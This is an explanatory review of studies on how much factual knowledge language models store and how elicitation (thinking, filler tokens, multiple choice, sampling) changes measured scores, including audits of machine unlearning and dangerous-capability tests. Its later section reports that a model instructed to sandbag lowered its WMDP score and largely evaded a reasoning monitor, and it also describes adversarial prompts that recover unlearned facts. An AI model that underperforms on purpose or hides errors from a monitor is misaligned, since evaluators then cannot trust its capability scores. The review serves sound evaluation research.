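The first two tasks measure storage. If the article was in the training data, the model was trained to predict Paterson's name after exactly this text, so showing it the same text should give it the best chance of producing the name. The contextual question is included because a model can continue a sentence correctly without stating the fact. For example, when a text about Dirk van Erp stops after "a Dutch American artisan", the article continues with "coppersmith", but a model might write "noted for his distinctive work".

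Each model did every task eight times at a temperature of 1, with an instruction to give only the answer. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each response correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", which includes refusals. A question's grade uses only the first two labels:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

Three correct responses, one incorrect, two partially correct and two refusals give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. Unlike plain accuracy, this grade doesn't fall when the model refuses to answer.

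A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that restore the article. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The models did the encoding tasks without *thinking*, meaning without writing any reasoning before the answer, because reasoning might let them work out a fact they had not stored. They answered the other questions both with and without it. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

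| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Facts that a model knew without thinking but had not encoded made up less than 0.5 per cent of the total for every model. Calderon and colleagues attributed these to noise and left them out.

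### What the models had stored

The 13 models came from Google and OpenAI, and included the companies' leading models of late 2025. Seven of them show the range of results, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
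| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent of all facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 per cent. With thinking, these failures fell to 12 and 11 per cent. These figures come from the full results in the revised paper and match those in Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 blog post, but the paper's introduction gives a range of 25 to 33 per cent for failures without thinking.

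In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. This difference is some evidence that the encoding tasks detect real storage, although the best models had few unencoded facts to test (only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro). *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect from training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made its direct recall more reliable without adding new facts, but only where the model already gave the correct answer occasionally.

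Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. But a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6 to 47 per cent, so recall also improved greatly with size.

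### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues then compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the articles, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap for all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

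Out of every 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro had stored about 35 that it couldn't recall directly, and had failed to store five or six. Earlier studies usually explained low scores on rare facts as a lack of room in the model, but that accounts for few of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. Thinking also improved recall more for rare facts (20.1 points) than for popular ones (11.3 points).

The gaps are harder to compare, because encoding is so close to 100 per cent that a large gap is impossible. If we count failures instead, rarity seems to affect storage at least as much as recall. Encoding failures rose elevenfold from popular to rare facts (0.5 to 5.5 per cent), while direct recall failures rose 2.4-fold (15.4 to 36.7 per cent). The first ratio is imprecise, since 0.5 per cent of the popular group is only about two facts. Page views are also an indirect measure of rarity, because they count how often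 people read an article rather than how often its facts appear in training data.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to state it in the other, which researchers call the *reversal curse*. For example, it might correctly name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names doesn't always make a valid question. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so WikiProfile's version includes the director's name.

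GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. The difference persisted when Calderon and colleagues included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

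Under multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Because the models can recognise the answer to a reverse question, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

Multiple choice may not test the reverse direction, though. The options for the question about Paterson's band include Love and Money, so a model that has only learned the fact forwards, from the band to its bassist, could check each option and pick the band whose bassist was Paterson. The question also rules out another option, Friends Again, by describing the band's founders as former members of it. If many reverse questions have distractors like this, the questions could be easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

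The encoding tasks also don't show whether a model has stored the link from object to subject, because both ask for the object. Calderon and colleagues made no reverse version, since the article's text often reveals the subject's name. A model that had never stored the link from Paterson to Love and Money could therefore still count as having encoded the fact, and its wrong answer to the reverse question would be classed as a recall failure.

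Some evidence suggests that models do store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. These methods worked only when the training made the model predict the entity that answers the reverse question. The models' internal representations also looked more like two entries, one for each direction, than a single fact that could be read either way. If commercial models work like this, some of the failures on reverse questions that WikiProfile counts as recall failures are really missing entries. This could affect the results considerably, since 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know failed only on reverse questions.

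### One task out of two against four out of four

The rule for encoding is much easier to satisfy than the rule for knowing, which would produce a gap even if restoring the article had no effect. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any task, with or without the article, and each result is independent of the others. The shares of facts it encodes and knows are then

$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

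These figures are close to GPT-5's, yet this model has no more difficulty reaching a fact without the article than with it.

Real results are not independent, because a model tends to pass or fail questions about the same fact together. The eight samples remove most random slips. A model that gives the right answer in 90 per cent of samples will pass a question 99.5 per cent of the time and all four questions 98 per cent of the time. Most failures must therefore have a systematic cause, such as the direction of the question or a fact the model retrieves only weakly.

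GPT-5's results on direct and reverse questions seem to be only weakly correlated. If they were independent, it would pass all four questions for 61 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and if they overlapped perfectly, for 74 per cent. It actually passed them for about 65 per cent, so adding the reverse questions lowers the score almost as much as it would if the two directions were unrelated. Without them, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly would fall from about 35 per cent to 17. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of the gap between storage and recall, because the direct questions require the same answer as the encoding tasks.

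Calderon and colleagues also tried five other pass marks. Under the strictest, 0.99, a model counts as encoding a fact only if it gets every graded response right on at least one of the encoding tasks. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so lucky passes can't explain much of the high encoding rate. Changing how partially correct answers were handled also had little effect, and resampling the eight responses moved the pass rates by less than a point.

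They also ran 104 statistical tests comparing the article's wording with everyday wording and found no significant difference. This shows that neither wording is harder on average, but a model could still pass one and fail the other on many individual facts, as happened with the paraphrased SimpleQA questions. Requiring correct answers to both wordings could then lower the model's score even though the averages match.

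None of these checks applies the same rule to encoding and knowing. The benchmark already has two tasks that would make this possible, because the contextual question is essentially the direct question preceded by the article's text. Comparing the pass rates on those two tasks alone would show how much the text helps.

Answer format is a less likely explanation for the gap, since the questions all ask for a bare answer and the grader accepts different wordings. Under exact match, format could easily have been the main explanation. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a base model answered with an exact match but a further-trained version did not. In 77.3 per cent of them, the new answer failed only because it was too wordy or in the wrong format, and adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the 300.

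### Whether the article gives the answer away

The restored text might also let a model guess a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove facts that were easy to guess. The prompt's examples of facts to reject include which country the Strait of Hormuz borders, when the text has already given the strait's name in Persian. But some of its examples of acceptable facts still look guessable. One text describes an ancient stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event, and the answer is the first modern Olympics. Another describes a prize-winning American novelist whose book was a finalist for a 2003 award, which a well-read person might guess was the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction.

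Gemma 3 1B's result gives a rough upper limit on how many facts are easy to guess. Given the same texts, it encoded only 14.3 per cent of the facts, and it had presumably stored some of those. Larger models probably guess better, though, because they know more about awards, bands and stadiums in general. A control that removed the names from each text, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT, would show how often a large model could produce the answer from the rest of the text.

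Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a related control for a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the hint also carries information, so a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without having stored the fact.

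To separate the two effects, they paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. A question about a host city might get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They chose pairs for which the model had originally given both tokens about the same probability, and used only questions for which the correct token was not among its leading choices. If the hint worked only by supplying information, the model should be equally confident in its continuation after either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

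That is good evidence of stored knowledge, but only for some of the facts. A model would get the same result if it recognised the right start on a fifth to a third of the questions and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Sok and colleagues also found that choosing the more confident continuation gave between a third and two-thirds of the gain from the correct token, so some of the answers recovered with a hint may be guesses. WikiProfile's texts are at least 30 words long, so they could make guessing easier than a single token does. They also contain more cues that help only if the model has stored the fact, such as the names of Paterson's three bandmates.

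### Facts outside Wikipedia

The finding that leading models have stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts applies only to facts like those in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could also measure storage in small models. Developers often train on Wikipedia, and even its least-viewed articles are more prominent than most of the web.

The filtering probably favours well-documented facts further. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to Google Search, answered every question, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. They also read 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. This was a sensible way to find errors, but it may have missed faulty questions that the models happened to pass.

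A model that has stored 98 per cent of WikiProfile's facts may have stored far fewer of those in SimpleQA Verified, which favours questions that leading models had got wrong. On the more obscure facts in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the verified answers to only 5.5 per cent of questions on average. Neither test has tasks that restore the original text, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the missing answers the models had stored. Calderon and colleagues designed their pipeline to work on other collections of documents. Running it on company reports, local news or scientific papers would show whether models store nearly all of those facts too.

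## Why thinking first helps with simple facts

Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2018. When asked for the year, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 2019 if it had to reply at once and 2018 if it could think first. The question requires no reasoning, and thinking adds nothing to a model's weights. The thinking text contained no useful information, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run.

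The example comes from *Thinking to Recall*, in which Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigate why thinking helps with such questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each can run with or without thinking using the same weights, so turning thinking on or off can't change *s*. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the latter drawn equally from the four hard-to-guess relations used in *Inside-Out*. A model graded the answers, so differences in wording should matter little.

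### Answers that come within reach

For each question, the researchers drew 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k. If each draw has a chance *q* of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* draws is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If thinking raises *q* from 5 to 20 per cent, pass@1 quadruples, but pass@100 barely moves because it was already above 99 per cent. If thinking raises *q* from 0.01 to 2 per cent, pass@1 gains 2 points, while pass@100 goes from 1 to 87 per cent. A gap between the thinking and non-thinking modes at large *k* must therefore come mostly from questions whose correct answers almost never appeared without thinking.

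Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gain often grew with *k*. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out correct answers that the models could not otherwise reach in practice.

The Qwen3-32B result calls for some caution because the two modes used different sampling settings. At each step, the model could choose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 80 per cent of the probability with thinking off, or 95 per cent with thinking on. The tighter limit removes rare answers, which matter at large *k*. The two Gemini models don't obviously have this problem, and Flash used identical settings in both modes.

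Thinking may also make a model's answers more varied, which Calderon and colleagues point out would raise the chance that at least one is correct without improving access to knowledge. By Epoch AI's count, 22 per cent of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates, and 100 guesses spread over more years will include the right one more often. Counting the distinct answers with and without thinking would show how much this matters. But greater variety is a poor explanation for the rise in Flash's single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, from 20.6 to about 28 per cent, because it doesn't make the average guess better.

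To compare models, the researchers reduced each pair of curves to one number, a weighted average of the relative gain that counts large *k* more heavily. With $A_k$ for pass@k when thinking is on and $B_k$ for pass@k when it is off, this number is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( A_k / B_k - 1 \right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Ω was higher for weaker models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. Part of the difference arises because Ω measures relative gain, so a rise from 10 to 15 per cent counts as a 50 per cent gain, while a rise from 50 to 55 per cent counts as only 10 per cent.

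They also used Ω to check whether thinking helps by breaking a question into steps. SimpleQA Verified labels about 90 per cent of its questions as single-step. The questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning gained no more than the rest, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the results were compatible with no gain on them. There were too few of these complex questions to rule out a moderate difference. But because most of the questions have only one step, splitting them into steps can't be the main source of the gain.

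A model can sometimes answer even a one-step question by inference. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model might work out where Oasis played their first gig from knowing that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, put on new bands. If the model hasn't stored the answer but infers it this way, the credit belongs in *f*. But inference is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since thinking helped far more with stored facts than with unstored ones on WikiProfile.

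### Meaningless text in place of thinking

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it begins to answer. Every extra token gives it another pass through those layers, and later tokens can build on the results of earlier ones. Thinking first might therefore help even if the text the model writes while thinking is meaningless.

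To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. These are the results for single answers:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

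The last row comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. Even if Flash had always answered those correctly, the filler would account for at least 60 per cent of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and at least 75 per cent on EntityQuestions. The filler did less well on Ω, which gives most weight to large *k*, and no length of filler matched ordinary thinking there.

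The researchers tested whether Flash works better just because thinking is switched on, as it might if most of its training took place in that mode. They gave it a single "Let me think." in the same mode, which helped less than the full-length filler, so the extra length must have contributed. On the Pennington question, Flash gave the right year after the long filler and a wrong one after the single copy.

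Adding filler improved performance on SimpleQA Verified up to a length of about 2,048 tokens, but performance then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The researchers don't establish why. Thousands of copies of one sentence are unlike anything a model normally reads, and this may eventually outweigh the benefit of extra computation.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler made of dots, numbers or letters could also help several open models on tasks that mostly combined recalled facts with a small calculation. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but not when it came before the question, as we would expect if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question. Filler did not always help, however. One large Qwen model improved from 43 to 47 per cent on a task about letters in recalled names but did not improve on addition.

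### Recalled facts as cues

Flash's ordinary thinking rarely contains a chain of logic, but it often lists candidate answers and related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these facts act as cues for the answer, an effect they call *factual priming*. They used Gemini models to extract the facts from each piece of thinking and remove any that repeated the question, stated the gold answer, or stated the answer Flash later gave. They then switched thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt.

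Flash did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length, so the content of thinking helps as well as its length. The facts helped even more when thinking mode was left on and they replaced the model's own thinking. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as ordinary thinking and took much less computation. The filter may have contributed to that result, because it also deleted statements that would have committed the model to a wrong answer.

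When asked to name the tenth King of Nepal with thinking off, Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but left the other nine kings. With the filtered list in the prompt and thinking off, Flash again answered Birendra. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it answered Prithvi, the seventh king.

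The filtered list still narrows the answer a good deal, because it shows that the question is about the Shah dynasty, rules out nine of its kings, and leaves only the ninth king's successor to name. But the model still has to recall Birendra's name from its weights, and it produced the other nine names itself, whereas the answer in El Hamdani and colleagues' lists came from a database. When a model writes its own hints, any answer they help it remember is evidence of parametric knowledge, so the gain should be counted in *p*.

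Another problem is that the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. A list that names the right person in passing gives the model a candidate to pick. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, even in a broader or more specific form. The remaining facts helped less than the original list but still considerably more than filler, so some of the original benefit may have come from seeing the answer, but not all of it.

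### When the recalled facts are false

The facts a model recalls while thinking may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked the extracted facts with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, thinking that contained only true facts ended in a correct answer 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for thinking that contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

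Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples with true and false facts within each question. They used questions with at least ten samples of each kind and plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with an expected slope of 1 if false facts made no difference.

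This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the shares plotted along the horizontal axis also flattens such a line. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and each was estimated from exactly ten samples, the slope would be about 0.83 even with no effect. Many questions probably had more than ten samples, so at least part of the effect is likely to be real. Comparing the average shares would be a better test. Deliberately inserting false facts would also help, since a model that starts from a wrong guess may produce false facts to support it.

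Flash's expected accuracy would rise from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions if it could choose only samples whose recalled facts were all true. But web search identified those samples, so the scores would no longer be closed-book.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.7 per cent of the questions and made right answers wrong on 7.5 per cent, a net gain of about 4 points. The model correctly named Australia as the country that administers Christmas Island when it answered directly, but chose the United Kingdom after thinking. Some of these changes are probably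 due to chance, because the model sampled its answers and two runs in the same mode would also differ.

### Training models to recall better

Models learn to think mostly by training on mathematics and code, which may not teach them how to retrieve facts they have learned. Ma and Hewitt found some evidence for this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. The phrase raised their scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 points. On mathematics, three models' scores fell slightly, while GPT-5.2's rose from 90.4 to 91.6 per cent.

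Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised GPT-OSS-20B's two-step score by 9.9 points, while training on the model's own successful thinking, without reinforcement learning, raised it by only 3.7. The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller on other tests, at 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA increase, from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, was not statistically significant.

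The trained model's thinking was slightly longer than the original model's, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA compared with 94, but not visibly better. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire thinking was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt note that the trained model often reaches the right answer earlier rather than reasoning more deeply. Training may therefore have improved its direct recall, or its choice between competing answers, more than its use of related facts.

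*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the use of related facts more directly. One model adds facts to a short retrieved list, and a second model with fixed weights answers from the extended list. The first model receives a reward when the second answers correctly. With Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions from 26.4 to 33.2 per cent. However, the reward doesn't stop the first model from writing the answer into the list, and the test isn't strictly closed-book because the list includes retrieved facts.

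### Reading a score with thinking off

Thinking first helps some models much more than others. The table shows results from Ma and Hewitt, Wang and colleagues, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two newer open models. The studies graded answers differently, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Model | Test | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 |
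| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA Verified | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 45.0 | 57.9 |

The first three models normally think before they answer, and Ma and Hewitt turned this off by forcing the thinking to be empty. This unfamiliar condition may have lowered the models' scores. The DeepSeek figures are for the highest thinking setting. At the middle setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 46.2 per cent, so nearly all of its gain came from the highest setting.

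Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared models with and without thinking in 30 pairs, including models from 2026, on questions ranging from well-known to very obscure facts. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though Li describes the effect as a flat bonus of about 2 points. The losses may not reflect worse recall, because Li attributes them largely to models declining more questions when they think. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest. This is consistent with thinking helping models retrieve stored facts, since they have probably stored few of the rarest ones.

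A score with thinking off therefore measures what a model can recall immediately. This is the right measure for a product that must answer at once, but it usually underestimates what the model has stored, and the size of the gap can't be inferred from another model's results. Comparing one model with thinking off to another with thinking on can be badly misleading. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly below the thinking scores that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for Claude Opus 4.6 (46.2 per cent) and GPT-5.4 (45.3). At its highest thinking setting, it leads both by more than 11 points.

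Testers also need to check that a model has stopped thinking. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with thinking disabled often reason in the answer. On open-ended questions, stricter conditions raised the share of responses containing only an answer from almost none to about 40 per cent, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed. Two "thinking off" scores may therefore differ because only one prompt let the model reason in its reply.

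## How elicitation changes conclusions about models

People often use a single accuracy figure to answer three questions about a model: what answer an ordinary user will get, what answer someone can get with more effort, and what knowledge the weights contain. Each question needs a different kind of test.

| Question | Suitable measurement | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| What answer will an ordinary user get? | One response at default settings, with wrong answers and refusals counted separately | A low score means the model lacks the knowledge |
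| What can someone draw out with effort? | The strongest elicitation available, including thinking and repeated attempts | A high score means users will get reliable answers |
| What do the weights contain? | Tests that restore context, rank answers or read activations, compared with a model that never saw the facts | A positive result means the model can give the answer when asked |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability tests at maximum effort. The company first says that maximum effort gives an upper bound on capabilities. Later it more accurately calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompts or further training could bring out more.

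Elicitation can also change which model looks better. This happened with InstructGPT when people judged the answers, with LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B when they were given solved examples, and with two Llama models when they were given a list of permitted names.

### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

*Machine unlearning* is extra training that aims to make a model forget particular facts, such as private details, while keeping everything else. Developers commonly check it by asking about those facts again and seeing whether the score falls. Several recent audits have asked about the facts in other ways.

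Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, chose claims from papers in the training data of OLMo, a family of open models. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, and divided the questions into two sets. One common unlearning method, applied with set 1, lowered OLMo's exact-match score on that set from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent. On set 2, which asked about the same claims, the score fell only from 89.2 to 88.2 per cent. A tester who had only set 1 would think that the model had lost much of the knowledge.

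Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses answers to the questions used in training, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. When they applied the same method with set 2, the score on set 2 fell by 5.6 points and the score on set 1 fell by 15.9, so set 1 may be easier to disturb. Llama-3-8B also scored 93.7 per cent on set 1 before any unlearning, although the researchers had used OLMo to check the questions. A model may be able to answer many of them from general knowledge or from the answer options, in which case removing the claims would not lower the score much.

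The language of the question can also change what we conclude about a model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, translated into several languages. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed TOFU's test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it in ordinary Hindi script. Bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 per cent of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation. The test is fairly lenient, because a model passes if a statistical comparison finds no clear difference between it and a model that never saw the facts.

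*Adversarial prompts*, which try to get around the unlearning, have produced larger reversals. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that they recovered the target information 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 per cent for a model with nothing removed. However, a manual check of ten responses matched the automatic verdict on only seven. Adversarial prompts may also contain hints, so the results need a comparison with a model that never learned the facts.

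In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) audited several versions of a small Llama model, including one of this kind. They sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question and used a classifier to judge whether each answer implied the gold answer. The table gives the estimated chance of at least one answer implying the gold answer in one attempt and in 128.

| Version of the model | 1 attempt (%) | 128 attempts (%) |
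|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts, nothing removed | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But a model that never saw the facts also "leaked" them 62.2 per cent of the time. The facts are about invented authors, so that figure must come from guesses and wrong answers marked correct. Compared with this baseline, GradDiff removed little, and NPO left about half of the original model's advantage at 128 attempts. BLUR-NPO leaked no more than the baseline, so its rise from 10.9 to 55.2 per cent is not evidence that knowledge survived.

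RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, is very good at preventing leaks, but its score is suspiciously low for a model that has forgotten the facts. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly, so one that almost never does in 128 attempts has probably kept some information about which answers to avoid.

Low scores also provide little information about a model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that linear probes could still read information about supposedly forgotten data. The amount of remaining information correlated with the models' vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data. This is evidence about what the weights contain, but an ordinary user might never see the information.

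### Low scores as reassurance

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. After unlearning with NPO, one of the models that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested scored 26 per cent on the biology questions, about what guessing among four options would give. Sampling more answers did not change the score. But when they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time, and when they gave it no options, it wrote gibberish. The model had stopped answering normally, so its low score doesn't establish how much knowledge it still stored.

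Developers sometimes cite low WMDP scores when they assess a new model's risks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Beam's score of 62.4 per cent on the chemistry questions limited compared with the 78.2 per cent scored by GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring model. It also warns that a forced-choice test does not directly measure the ability to cause harm. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly finds that its model scored at or below other open models on the cyber questions. Both reports also include tests in which models carry out tasks.

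Comparing a model with others is more informative than its score alone, but only if the same elicitation suits all of them. Beam's test compared the probabilities of the answer options and used no solved examples. The effects of examples and thinking vary so much between models that a different set-up could change the gap between them.

Refusals can make a score misleadingly low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.0 per cent. These scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Excluding those 16 responses gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, also above the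 warning level. The 90 per cent is a cautious upper bound, because Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly.

The adjustment also raised Astra's scores on OpenAI's three other tests of laboratory knowledge, but none crossed its warning level. Removing refusal training doesn't always raise a score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained to be helpful without refusing scored 0.35.

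A model may also answer badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, its WMDP accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. These results show that Astra can underperform when told to, but they aren't evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, the drop is about as large as the gap between Beam and GLM-5.3, so a gap of that size can't by itself show that one model knows more than another.

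Outside evaluators try to reduce these problems by testing less restricted versions of a model. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and supplied a variant without learned refusals. On one task, the variant set a new high score, while the version intended for release refused the task. Both results are useful, the first for judging the model's underlying capability and the second for judging what ordinary users can get from it.

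The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that weak elicitation can make evaluators underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's latent capabilities long after its release.

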